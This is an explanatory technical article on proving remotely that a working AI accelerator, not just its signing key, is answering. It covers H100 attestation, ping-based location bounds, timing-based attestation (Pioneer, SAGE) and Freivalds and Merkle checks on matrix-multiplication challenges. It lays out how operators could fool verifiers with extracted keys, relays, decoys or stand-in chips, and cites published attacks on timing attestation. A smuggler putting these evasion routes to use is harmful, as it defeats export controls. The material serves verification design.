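# Timed performance challenges as proof that a working AI accelerator, and not only its key, is answering

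## Why does a valid signature not show that a whole chip is answering?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for machine-learning arithmetic, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), together with its attached memory. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100 chips to China through 2025. Regulators therefore want to check, without sending an inspector each time, that an accelerator sold to a data centre in one country is still working there.

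The usual proposal is to send the chip a question over the network and examine the reply. The verifier is the party that sends the question, times the reply and checks it. The operator controls both the machine under test and the cable, and may want to deceive the verifier. The verifier therefore needs a way to tell what kind of thing produced the reply, and existing schemes rely on a secret key inside the chip for this.

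### Challenge, signature and attestation

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The private key turns a message into a signature, and the public key lets anyone check that signature but not make a new one. To test whether a device holds a particular private key, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, the device signs the number, and the verifier checks the signature. Nobody could predict the number, so the operator cannot have stored the signature beforehand.

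NVIDIA burns a different private key, called a device key, into the fuses of each H100 so that the chip can prove its identity. It keeps the matching public key to issue a certificate for it. The verifier checks the certificate against NVIDIA's certificate authority, which shows that the key belongs to a device NVIDIA made, and also checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for a single GPU of the later Blackwell generation. The H100's private key is 384 bits long, so a 48-byte secret is used to identify a package with 80 gigabytes of memory.

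Remote attestation tests a device's condition as well as its identity. The device signs a description of its state along with the random number, and the verifier compares the description with what it expected. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for this. In its terms, an "attesting environment" holds the signing key and collects measurements of a "target environment". NVIDIA's checking tool verifies the signature on a GPU's measurements and then compares them with a file of reference values for the intended software and hardware state.

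Some of these measurements do concern hardware. On certain GPUs of the H100's generation, NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels, and it had to warn customers that this repair could make attestation fail because it changed the measurements. But the verifier learns all this from a signed description, and a person with a copy of the key could sign whatever description the verifier expected. The test never requires the memory to store data or the arithmetic units to multiply numbers.

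Birkholz and colleagues define the attesting and target environments as "co-located in one entity". Their architecture depends on this assumption, which a signature cannot prove. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, Parno described what can happen when it is false, using the example of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many ordinary computers. The manufacturer's certificate guarantees that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but does not identify the machine containing that TPM. Malicious software on a user's computer can therefore forward the user's questions to a genuine TPM in the attacker's possession and return its answers. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, and Fink noted in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) that attestation does not detect it.

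Disconnecting the computer from the network does not solve the problem either. An attacker who physically has the TPM can extract its private key and give it to the malicious software, which can then imitate the TPM perfectly on its own. Both attacks, forwarding the question and copying the key, also apply to accelerators.

### How a fast reply bounds distance

A signature does not depend on where the signer is. *Mind the Gap*, an essay by Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs services on attested cloud machines, points out that an attestation looks the same from a large data centre as from a garage. Ping-based location verification tries to establish the chip's location by timing an exchange. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

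Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes the resulting bound as

D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D the greatest possible distance in kilometres. A landmark measures the round trip, so it has to halve its reading first. A signed reply after 10 milliseconds puts the signer within 1,000 kilometres. The true distance is normally a good deal smaller, since signing and congested routers use up part of the time. If the verifier worries that the operator has a radio or satellite link, it can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The bound then grows to 1,500 kilometres, and no technology can beat it.

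The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, while a slow one is hardly evidence of anything. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, roughly nine times as far away. It suggests a hard limit in milliseconds, because the verifier cannot rule out a forbidden location if a reply takes longer. Honest chips will sometimes miss such a limit. If distance is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, IAPS estimates that chips quite near a landmark might reply too slowly to prove they are near it in more than half of cases, though this rests only on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real ping times.

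The signing also has to be quick. The TPMs that Parno considered took half a second or more to sign. Light can circle the earth about four times in half a second, so a time limit long enough for these TPMs to sign can't rule out any place on the planet.

Ping-based verification still compares well with the alternatives. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team had reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met the team's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pinging did.

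NVIDIA has built its own location verification software. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as optional software that uses the GPUs' confidential computing features, which also provide attestation. The Decoder added that it estimates location from network delay, without GPS. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification, and NVIDIA has privately told one of the bill's cosponsors that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

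### The assumption about the key

Ping-based verification relies on two premises. The first is that something that can sign with the device key is within D kilometres of the landmark. The second is that the key is inside the working accelerator. If both are true, the working accelerator is within D kilometres of the landmark. The timing and the signature together establish the first premise, but they provide no evidence for the second.

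IAPS lists among its assumptions that the chip can keep its key confidential. If it cannot, an operator could move the actual chip elsewhere and leave a decoy to respond, as Tee and Happel (2026) describe in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A decoy here is a device that holds a registered accelerator's device key but is not that working accelerator. Smugglers seem to have tried something similar on human inspectors, since a document on chip smuggling from Senator Cotton's office mentions servers meant "to fool auditors".

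A valid signature is evidence that the chip is present only if nobody has extracted its key. Flashbots recounts that researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from trusted hardware, including current server processors. That does not show that anyone has extracted an H100's key, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's protections do not cover. NVIDIA designed those protections mainly for customers who rent a GPU in someone else's data centre and want to keep their data private from its owner. In a smuggling case, the owner is the adversary and has the chip on a bench, with months to work on it. A verifier that relies on the key alone therefore depends on a resistance to physical attack that NVIDIA does not promise.

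### What else there is to test

An accelerator is harder to copy than a key, which suggests testing the accelerator directly. A performance-bound challenge is a fresh random task that only hardware with enough speed or memory can finish within the time limit. The verifier sends a seed, a short random value from which the chip generates the full task. The design of such a task depends on four parts of the accelerator.

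The tensor cores speed up matrix multiplication (GEMM), the multiplying of large grids of numbers that dominates AI work. An ordinary processor can do the same multiplication and, given suitable rounding rules, get the same answer, but much more slowly. A correct product is therefore evidence of tensor cores only if it arrives quickly.

The original H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in stacks inside the accelerator's package, and a challenge can test for that capacity. Capacity alone is weak evidence, because a cheap server can have as much ordinary memory.

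The bandwidth of that memory, the rate at which the chip can read and write it, is harder to match. It is a few terabytes per second, so an H100 can read its entire memory in a few hundredths of a second. Ordinary server memory cannot easily support a task that needs both this capacity and this bandwidth.

The link to the host, the ordinary computer in which the accelerator sits, is far slower. In the H100's confidential mode NVIDIA measured roughly 4 gigabytes per second, the limit being how fast the host's processor can encrypt. At that rate it takes 20 seconds to fill 80 gigabytes. The link is faster with encryption off, and Blackwell chips with a compatible processor can encrypt in line and skip some of the copying, but HBM remains much faster than either. The slow link matters in two ways. A verifier cannot ship a large task into the accelerator in a short time, which is why the chip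 has to expand the task from a seed. And an impostor with too little memory of its own cannot quickly borrow the host's. (An impostor is whatever hardware computes the answer in place of the registered accelerator.)

According to NVIDIA, confidential mode does not reduce arithmetic speed or HBM bandwidth, so in principle a verifier could run such a task with the attestation features switched on. Signing needs almost none of this hardware. A small security processor on the chip does it, and could still produce a valid signature if the tensor cores were broken or missing.

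### Six claims that are easy to run together

"The chip passed the test" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

1. Key: the device key is present, in the sense that something able to sign with it took part in the reply.
2. Class: hardware of this class, with its speed and memory, is present.
3. Count: one such chip exists for each registered key.
4. Identity: it is this very chip, the one the manufacturer registered.
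5. Place: the chip is near the landmark.
6. Time: the other claims are true now, and not only at some earlier test.

A signature over a fresh random number supports the claim about the key. A fast signature also locates the signer, but this supports the claim about place only if the signer and the accelerator are still together. Neither the signature nor its speed provides much evidence about class or count.

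Not every verifier needs all six. If the aim is to limit how much computing power reaches a forbidden country, class, count and place may be enough, because an operator who sends the registered H100 abroad has to keep a second H100 in its slot. If the aim is to trace a smuggled chip to its original sale, identity matters too.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that signed values may be much older than the signature, even when a fresh random number shows that the signature is recent. They also warn that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". That suits a customer who is about to load private data, but it is less useful to a regulator, because the chip can be packed in a crate the day after it passes.

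### Five ways to cheat

A valid signature can mislead in five cases, which differ in where the key is and what does the computing.

- Case A is a copied key on a cheap device with no accelerator. The operator extracts the key, installs it on a small computer near the landmark and takes the accelerator away.
- Case B is a copied key with a distant accelerator doing the work. The decoy near the landmark signs, but forwards any heavy task to hardware elsewhere and returns the answer as its own. This forwarding is a relay, and whether the extra travel time exposes it depends on the distance and on how long the task takes.
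- Case C is a key still locked in its security part, which the operator has separated from the accelerator. Nobody has to extract anything, and the signature is genuine. If the key sits in a separate chip on the circuit board, as it would with a TPM, the separation could be fairly simple. The H100 keeps its key on the same piece of silicon as the tensor cores, so there the likelier form is a broken chip whose security processor still works.
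- Case D is one accelerator answering for many keys. An operator with a hundred registered chips keeps one, sends ninety-nine abroad, and lets the one that remains take each key's challenge in turn.
- Case E is a different or weaker accelerator standing in. It might be an older data-centre chip, a gaming card or a model with less memory.

The signature is valid in all five cases, and the ping is fast when the signer is near the landmark. The table describes the accelerator, if any, behind each reply.

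| Case | Right class? | One chip per key? | The registered chip? | Near the landmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No |
| B | Yes, if the distant chip is | If it serves no other key | Possibly | No |
| C | Only through a relay | Only through a relay | Only through a relay | No |
| D | Yes | No | For one key at most | Yes |
| E | Only if it is as strong | If each key has its own stand-in | No | Yes |

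Case A looks the easiest to expose, because a small computer will fail any task that needs an accelerator. Case B is harder because the distant accelerator may be the registered chip itself, running in the country it was never supposed to reach. It would then pass every remote test of speed, memory and identity, and the verifier would have only the reply time as evidence of its location.

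## Can reply time alone show what hardware and code produced an answer?

Security researchers used reply time to check a computer's code, though not its hardware, well before anyone proposed using it for AI chips. In timing-based attestation, a machine performs a task instead of describing its state, because an attacker can fake a description. The verifier sends a random number, and the machine uses it to compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every part of the machine's program. The verifier then checks both the checksum and how long it took to arrive.

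SWATT, which Arvind Seshadri and colleagues introduced in 2004 for small embedded devices, computes a checksum of the device's memory, reading it in a pseudo-random order that depends on the verifier's number. If an attacker has overwritten part of the memory, a checksum of the real contents will be wrong, so the attacker has to keep a clean copy of the overwritten part and redirect to it any read that would touch the malicious code. Because the attacker can't predict which reads those will be, they have to insert a test before every read, and over a very large number of reads the extra instructions add up to a visible delay. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), which brought the method to GPUs, notes that SWATT covers the entire memory, which takes prohibitively long on machines with a lot of it.

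### A program with no time to spare

In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues moved the idea to an ordinary server processor, an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon. Pioneer's checksum covers only the checking program itself. That small program can measure other software once the verifier trusts it.

On each pass through its main loop, the program reads a randomly chosen word of its own code and mixes it into the running checksum, together with a fresh pseudo-random number and some of the processor's internal state. The mixing alternates between addition and exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕) so that the result depends on the order of the steps. For example, ((a ⊕ b) + c) ⊕ d usually differs from (a ⊕ b) + (c ⊕ d), so an attacker cannot save time by computing two halves in parallel. If the code has n words, the chance that some word is still unread after k × n × ln n reads is at most n^(1−k). With 1,000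 words, that chance is at most one in a thousand after about 14,000 reads.

The timing test depends on the checksum program being the fastest one that gives the right answer on that processor. An attacker who knows a faster program can use the time saved for forgery. Seshadri and colleagues call this requirement time-optimality and describe proving it as an open problem. Their own code probably did not quite meet it. Intel had not published how the processor breaks up its instructions, so they arranged the program by trial and error. They found places where an extra do-nothing instruction added no time, and an attacker could have used those places without slowing the program.

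The verifier can compensate for a small delay per pass by asking for more passes. Seshadri and colleagues imagined the best possible attacker, one with no network delay and with the program already loaded into the processor's fast memory. That attacker starts a fixed 0.2516 milliseconds ahead. The number of passes N then has to satisfy

N > f × a / o

where f is the processor's clock speed, a the attacker's head start and o the number of extra clock cycles that the forgery costs per pass. The cheapest forgery they found cost 0.6 cycles. At 2.8 gigahertz the formula gives just under 1.2 million passes. They settled on 1.25 million, and then doubled it to allow for variation in network delay. The whole run took about 49 milliseconds, of which the forgery would account for roughly half a millisecond more.

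Seshadri and colleagues tested this for two hours at each of two places on a local network. No forged checksum arrived within the time limit, but at the second place 5 of 60 honest ones arrived too late. They assumed that the verifier knew the processor's model, clock speed and memory delay, that nobody had overclocked the processor, and that the machine could communicate only with the verifier during the test. They suggested using a direct cable to ensure this isolation.

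### Across an office network

Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues at the US research organisation MITRE tested a similar system under less favourable conditions in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (2012). They used 31 identical Dell PCs running Windows XP, with ten network links between the PCs and the verifier. Each PC made the same 2.5 million passes, which took about 111 milliseconds. Their forgery used 14 instructions where the genuine program used 5, and slowed the whole run by an average of 1.7%, or just under 2 milliseconds.

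That was enough to detect. The standard deviation of the honest times was 0.139 milliseconds or less on 30 of the 31 PCs and 0.436 milliseconds on the other. Limits that the researchers set from one PC also worked for the others. No PC produced more than two honest results in a row outside another PC's limits, whereas an attacker would produce a long run of results outside them.

For a verifier of AI chips this result is useful in one way and discouraging in another. Machines of the same model keep almost the same time, so a regulator might calibrate a test once per model instead of once per chip. But for the same reason a timing of this kind can't tell one chip from the next. (The security chips in the PCs behaved differently. When Kovah and colleagues used the TPMs' internal clocks as the stopwatch, TPMs of the same model gave different readings, so each would have needed its own baseline.)

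Network delays also vary much less in an office than over the internet. Kovah and colleagues judged that, over a wide-area network, a purely software-based test would have to run for a prohibitively long time before the attacker's delay stood out from the jitter. A landmark hundreds of kilometres from a data centre has to work over that kind of network.

### SAGE on an NVIDIA A100

SAGE applies the method to the A100, the data-centre GPU that NVIDIA sold before the H100. The verifier is a program that runs in an enclave, a protected area of the host's Intel processor. It loads the checksum program onto the GPU, sends the challenge and starts timing.

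1. The verifier sends a separate seed to each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors, the units into which the GPU divides its arithmetic. Each one uses its seed to fill its threads' registers (the small, very fast stores next to the arithmetic units) with pseudo-random values.
2. The program occupies the whole chip. Each multiprocessor runs 2,048 threads with 32 registers apiece, which uses up all 65,536 of its registers. An attacker who needs one more has to keep the value in slower shared memory, where an access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4.
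3. Each thread reads a word of the program from an address that depends on its current checksum, and adds the word to the checksum. Nobody can know the next address without having done the previous steps.
4. The read takes 250 to 500 cycles. The thread fills the wait with shifts and additions that also change the result, and it alternates between two kinds of instruction so that two of the chip's arithmetic pipelines stay busy.
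5. In the versions with self-modifying code, the program then overwrites part of one of its own instructions with the current checksum, so that the instruction does something different on the next pass.
6. At the end the GPU adds the threads' checksums together and returns a single value. The verifier recomputes it and compares the time with the limit.

If the checksum is correct and arrives in time, the two sides use it as a short-lived secret to agree on an encryption key. The GPU then accepts only commands that carry proof of that key.

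Getting the program close to time-optimal took a lot of work, partly because NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions. Ivanov and colleagues decoded the instruction format and built a tool to write the instructions directly. Their checksum ran around 230% faster than the version optimised by NVIDIA's assembler. If they had relied on NVIDIA's tools, an attacker who did the same decoding could have computed the checksum with more than half of the time limit left.

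The best version had a loop of 428 instructions and no self-modifying code. Over 100 runs of 100,000 passes each, it took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. About one honest run in 200 would miss that limit and have to start again. When they added one idle instruction to the loop, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum they report is 0.4966 seconds, still above the limit.

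This is impressively sensitive, but the gap between 0.4964 and 0.4966 seconds is a fifth of a millisecond, which would be lost in the ordinary variation of an internet connection. The experiment also tests only half of time-optimality, since it gives good evidence that adding to the program slows it down but weak evidence that nobody can write a shorter one. Ivanov and colleagues expect that shortcuts exist for some long sequences of shifts, so they break these up with random memory reads to make a shortcut take more time than it saves.

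| Version | Average time on the A100 | Share of peak speed | Verifier's own check (AMD / Intel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| The same, with one idle instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Self-modifying code | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47.0 s |
| Self-modifying code with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The self-modifying code is meant to stop what Seshadri and colleagues call a memory copy attack, in which the attacker runs an altered checksum program but has it read a clean copy of the original. A program that has to rewrite itself as it runs must read the same code it executes. The A100 keeps recent instructions in a cache and has no command for discarding them, so the only way to make it load a rewritten instruction is to make the loop too big for the cache. The loop grew to 8,342 instructions, and the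 multiprocessors spent so long waiting for them that utilisation fell to 75%.

A quarter of the chip's capacity is then idle, and an attacker might use it for extra work without slowing anything down. Ivanov and colleagues did not run the one-instruction test on this version, and they concede that the large loop limits the delay an attacker would cause. An inner loop restored full utilisation, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check one answer, which they considered impractical. So SAGE has a version with tight timing and a version with the defence against copying, but no practical version with both. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could fix this with a small hardware change, since a similar command already exists for the data cache.

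Even the simplest version takes the verifier 21.6 seconds on an AMD server processor, or 102 seconds on the Intel one, to check half a second of GPU work. This delay doesn't weaken the test, because only the GPU has to meet the time limit and the verifier can work out the answer before it sends the challenge. But checking 10,000 chips once would take the faster machine 60 hours, and a regulator would much rather have a task that is hard to do but easy to check.

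SAGE's assumptions are harder to apply to smuggled chips than its timings are, because a smuggler owns the machine and can choose what goes into it. SAGE's verifier sits in the same machine as the GPU, connected by a link with a delay of about half a microsecond, and needs the GPU's model, core count, memory design and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues justify this by assuming that the machine's owner knows the configuration and that the attacker is a remote intruder who can change only software. In the preprint, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) allowed the attacker physical access to everything except the inside of the GPU chip, but they also assumed that the test runs on the fastest GPU available, so that no other GPU could help the attacker.

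### The case against timing

Four years after Pioneer, *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented two general attacks on software-based attestation, along with specific attacks on SWATT and a related family of schemes, all tested on commercially available sensors. The first general attack uses return-oriented programming, in which the attacker plants a list of addresses that makes the processor run fragments of legitimate code in a malicious sequence. This lets the malicious program leave the checked memory before the checksum starts and return when it has finished. The second compresses the legitimate code, hides the malicious program in the freed space, and decompresses the legitimate code when the checksum needs to read it.

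Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of Pioneer's designers, published a refutation in 2010. Kovah and colleagues cite it for the point that these schemes are mainly meant to show that code is unmodified, which is a narrower aim than controlling everything the processor does next. Kovah's group set the compression attack aside because Castelluccia and colleagues had admitted that it changes the timing. They took the return-oriented attack more seriously, especially after an outside tester independently found a simpler form of it, and added the relevant return addresses to their checksum.

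This closed one route back for the attacker but left others open. Kovah and colleagues wrote an attack that puts itself at the front of Windows' queue of postponed tasks, removes its changes before the check and reinstalls them just afterwards. Their checksum did not detect it. They thought it futile to try to add every such route to the checksum, and suggested staggering the checks across several processors so that the attacker cannot tell when the last one ends. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, who include two of the 2009 critics, later looked for inexpensive hardware support instead, writing that software-only techniques "lack concrete security guarantees".

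Another attack is set up before the timing starts. Processors often keep separate caches for instructions and data, and *Secure Remote Attestation* (Jakobsson, 2018) describes how Glenn Wurster loaded different contents into the two caches under the same address. The processor then runs the malicious program while the checksum reads the clean one. Pioneer's program is small enough to stay in the cache, so the redirection adds no delay during the timed part. Jonathon Giffin and colleagues showed that self-modifying code defeats this attack. Jakobsson instead proposes making the checksum program so large that any redirection forces slow fetches from main memory. About 4,000 such fetches would add half a millisecond on a 3.4-gigahertz processor.

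The blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), written in the month Pioneer appeared, argued that existing commercial software could defeat Pioneer. This software was the virtual machine monitor, which runs an entire operating system inside a simulated computer. Seshadri and colleagues had argued that such a monitor would lose time because it would have to step in at every pass. The post called their assumptions about modern monitors unfounded and described VMware's product as "an existence proof of the system's vulnerability".

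These disputes were hard to settle because nobody had stated precisely what conditions a secure scheme had to meet. In 2013, Frederik Armknecht and colleagues formally defined the attacker's goal and resources, described a generic scheme that covers most of the published ones, and derived conditions under which it is provably secure. Someone still has to show that a particular program on a particular chip meets those conditions. In 2019, Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo went further by building the checksum from polynomials and evaluating them with Horner's rule, which uses one multiplication and one addition per coefficient. They showed that no other method of evaluating these polynomials does better in time and memory. Ivanov and colleagues leave adapting this result to GPUs for future work.

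### From code to hardware

Most of these objections matter less when the verifier is looking for a missing chip and only needs to know whether a working accelerator computed the answer. An operator who runs an altered checksum program on a genuine A100 deceives a verifier who is checking the code, but the A100 is still there. The same is true if a rootkit hides during the check.

Time-optimality still matters, though for a different reason. Suppose that any program needs at least W operations to get the right answer, and that the hardware performs S operations per second. Then the reply time T cannot be less than W/S, and so

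S ≥ W / T

A correct answer in half a second therefore sets a minimum speed for whatever produced it. In the older schemes, the verifier assumes the hardware's speed, S, is known and uses the reply time to draw conclusions about the program. A verifier of AI chips needs to know the amount of work, W, to draw conclusions about the hardware. Reply time alone can't determine both S and W. If W is only a guess, the minimum speed is too, and an operator who finds a shortcut that halves W can pass with a chip half as fast.

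A verifier who wants to tell an A100 from an ordinary server has more room for error than SAGE, which is designed to detect one extra instruction in a loop of 428. Ivanov and colleagues' AMD processor took 44 times as long as the GPU to compute the same checksum. They had no particular reason to make the checksum fast on that processor, so a determined impostor would do better, but it would have to be far faster to pass.

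As published, SAGE addresses none of cases A to E, because it trusts the machine's owner and does not use a device key. If a regulator could put a trusted verifier next to each chip and required the device key to sign the checksum, cases A and C would fail because the reply would be too slow, as long as the copied key or the separated security part had no access to a working accelerator. Case D, one chip answering for many keys, would fail if the verifier challenged all the keys at once, since each checksum occupies every multiprocessor and a second one would roughly double the time.

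Pioneer and SAGE assume that no faster machine is helping, which excludes Case B, where a distant accelerator is that helper. When Kovah and colleagues had one PC forward its challenge to another, forwarding added only about 1.5 milliseconds, and a slower machine could answer sooner by forwarding to a faster one.

In case E, where a different accelerator stands in for the A100, the checksum would expose a chip that is too slow at integer shifts, multiplications and additions, which the A100 runs in its ordinary arithmetic pipelines. The test does not use the tensor cores. It also barely uses the 40 gigabytes of HBM, because the data that the checksum reads would fit many times over in the chip's 40-megabyte cache. A gaming card with fast integer units and little memory might well pass, even though it would be a poor substitute for an A100 in training a large model.

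## How can a challenge demand full arithmetic speed and still be cheap to check?

SAGE's verifier has to repeat all of the GPU's work on a slower processor, which is why its checks take so long. A challenge that uses matrix multiplication avoids this, because anyone who has the two input matrices and a claimed product can check the product with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to produce it. Matrix multiplication is also the arithmetic that an accelerator does fastest.

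### Freivalds' check

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose that A, B and C are n × n matrices, and that the responder (whatever hardware is answering) returns C as the product AB. The verifier picks a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 at random, and compares

A(Br) with Cr

If C is the correct product AB, Cr always equals A(Br), because (AB)r = A(Br). The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors. Each of these multiplications takes n² multiply-adds, whereas multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³.

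If C is wrong, the matrix D = C − AB has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The two vectors can agree in position i only if

D_i1 r_1 + D_i2 r_2 + … + D_in r_n = 0

If every entry of r except r_j is fixed, the other terms add up to some number s, and the condition becomes D_ij r_j = −s. Since D_ij is not zero, at most one of the two values 0 and 1 satisfies it, so a wrong product passes with probability at most one half. With k independent vectors, the probability falls to 2^(−k). The verifier can reduce this probability much further by working modulo a large prime p and drawing each entry of r from all p values. At most one of those values satisfies the condition, so a wrong product passes a single round with probability at most 1/p.

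*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) used n = 32,768 on an H100. At that size, computing the product takes 32,768³, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, multiply-adds. One round of checking takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, which is 11,000 times fewer. The paper used five rounds with 0/1 vectors, which still take 2,000 times fewer multiply-adds than computing the product but can let a wrong product through as often as once in 32.

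### An answer too big to send

The n = 32,768 product has about 1.07 billion entries, or 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's standard matrix library took 26 milliseconds to multiply 8-bit matrices requiring 1.5 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. At that rate, the n = 32,768 product would take about 60 milliseconds with 8-bit numbers. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at about half its 8-bit speed, so the 16-bit product should take about 0.12 seconds.

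Sending the 2.1-gigabyte answer over a 10-gigabit connection takes 1.7 seconds, so the verifier would mostly be timing the network. In the H100's confidential mode, just moving the answer across the link to the host takes half a second. *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for a blockchain whose miners train models, notes that a miner may also need longer to download two matrices than to multiply them. Sending a seed instead of the matrices avoids that download, but the answer still has to be uploaded.

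Bigger matrices help a little, because the work grows as n³ and the answer only as n². On that 10-gigabit connection, though, the matrices would have to be about 14 times as wide before computing took as long as sending, and each would then fill more than 400 gigabytes.

If the verifier asks only for Cr, which is 32,768 numbers instead of a billion, the responder can avoid computing C. It can compute A(Br), which equals Cr, as the verifier does. That takes 2.1 billion multiply-adds instead of 35 trillion, and a desktop computer could do it quickly. The same shortcut works for any weighted sum of C's entries in which each entry's weight is a number for its row times a number for its column, provided the responder knows those numbers in advance.

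A hash of C has no such shortcut, because it depends on every bit of the product. But a verifier that receives only the hash can't run Freivalds' check, so it has to compute C to know what the hash should be.

### Committing before the question

The hash becomes more useful if the verifier asks for part of C afterwards. The responder hashes each row of C, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one 32-byte value is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root. The root is a commitment, which means it fixes the answer before the verifier reveals which parts it will check. The verifier stops the clock when the root arrives. The hashing adds little to the time. In Komargodski and Weinstein's benchmarks, the GPU hashed its input matrices at roughly a terabyte per second, and at that speed 2.1 gigabytes takes about 2 milliseconds.

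Revealing r at this point and asking for Cr would still not work. A responder that had committed to junk could compute A(Br) once it knew r, and the verifier could not detect the mismatch from an ordinary Merkle root. The verifier has to see some of the committed entries, so it picks rows at random, and the responder sends each one with the 15 hashes that connect it to the root. At 16 bits per entry a row is about 65 kilobytes, so 100 rows come to 6.5 megabytes. The verifier computes Br once, and checking each row then takes only a few tens of thousands of multiply-adds.

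If the responder left a fraction f of the rows uncomputed, s random openings all miss those rows with probability (1 − f)^s. A responder that skipped 10% of the rows passes 100 openings about once in 38,000 tries. One that skipped 1% passes more than a third of the time, but it has still done 99% of the work within the time limit, which is nearly all the verifier wanted to establish.

### Sum-check

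An alternative to opening rows is a short mathematical conversation about the whole product, called the sum-check protocol. Justin Thaler adapted it to matrix multiplication in 2013. Write each row and column number as 15 binary digits, since 2¹⁵ = 32,768. For each matrix there is exactly one polynomial that has degree at most one in every digit and equals the matrix's entries whenever all the digits are 0 or 1. Call these polynomials a, b and c. They also have values when the "digits" are other numbers, and for any x and y

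c(x, y) = Σ a(x, z) b(z, y)

where the sum runs over all 32,768 binary values of z.

1. The verifier picks random x and y modulo a large prime p, and the responder states c(x, y).
2. The responder sends a quadratic polynomial showing how the sum depends on the first digit of z.
3. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total. It then replaces that digit with a random number, and the polynomial's value there becomes the new total.
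4. They do the same for the other 14 digits. Only a single product a(x, z) b(z, y) is left, and the verifier computes that from the seed.

To defend a false total, the responder must send a false quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance that a false quadratic passes in at least one of the 15 rounds is at most 30/p. The responder sends fewer than 50 numbers in total.

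Thaler's protocol also adds only around n² steps to the responder's multiplication. But the responder can pass the check without doing that multiplication, so passing doesn't prove effort in a speed test. The value c(x, y) is a weighted sum of C's entries, where each weight is one number for the entry's row times one for its column. This lets the responder find c(x, y) without computing C, and it can produce the quadratics without C too. The shortcut does no harm for Thaler's purpose, which was to let clients get correct results from an untrusted server. A verifier who wants evidence of effort has to make the responder commit to c before it learns x and y. That takes a polynomial commitment, a more elaborate kind of commitment that lets the responder prove the committed polynomial's value at a chosen point.

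Such proofs can be slow to produce. Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs*, ran an earlier, general-purpose interactive proof on a GPU and made the prover 40 to 120 times faster, but it still took 100 to 500 times as long as an ordinary sequential program that proved nothing. Thaler's method for matrices adds far less overhead, and the field has advanced considerably since 2012, but Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, still describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally demanding for matrices of the size used in mining. The delay would not weaken a speed test, because the responder can build the proof after the clock has stopped. But building it would use accelerator time, and a verifier that can accept a few megabytes of opened rows has little reason to require it.

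### Answers prepared in advance

A verifier with its own trusted accelerator doesn't need proofs. It picks a seed, computes C and keeps only the hash. Later it sends the seed, and the chip under test has to return the same hash within the time limit. At 0.12 seconds each, one accelerator could prepare 10,000 challenges in 20 minutes, compared with 60 hours for SAGE's verifier. Each chip needs its own seed, because otherwise operators could share answers.

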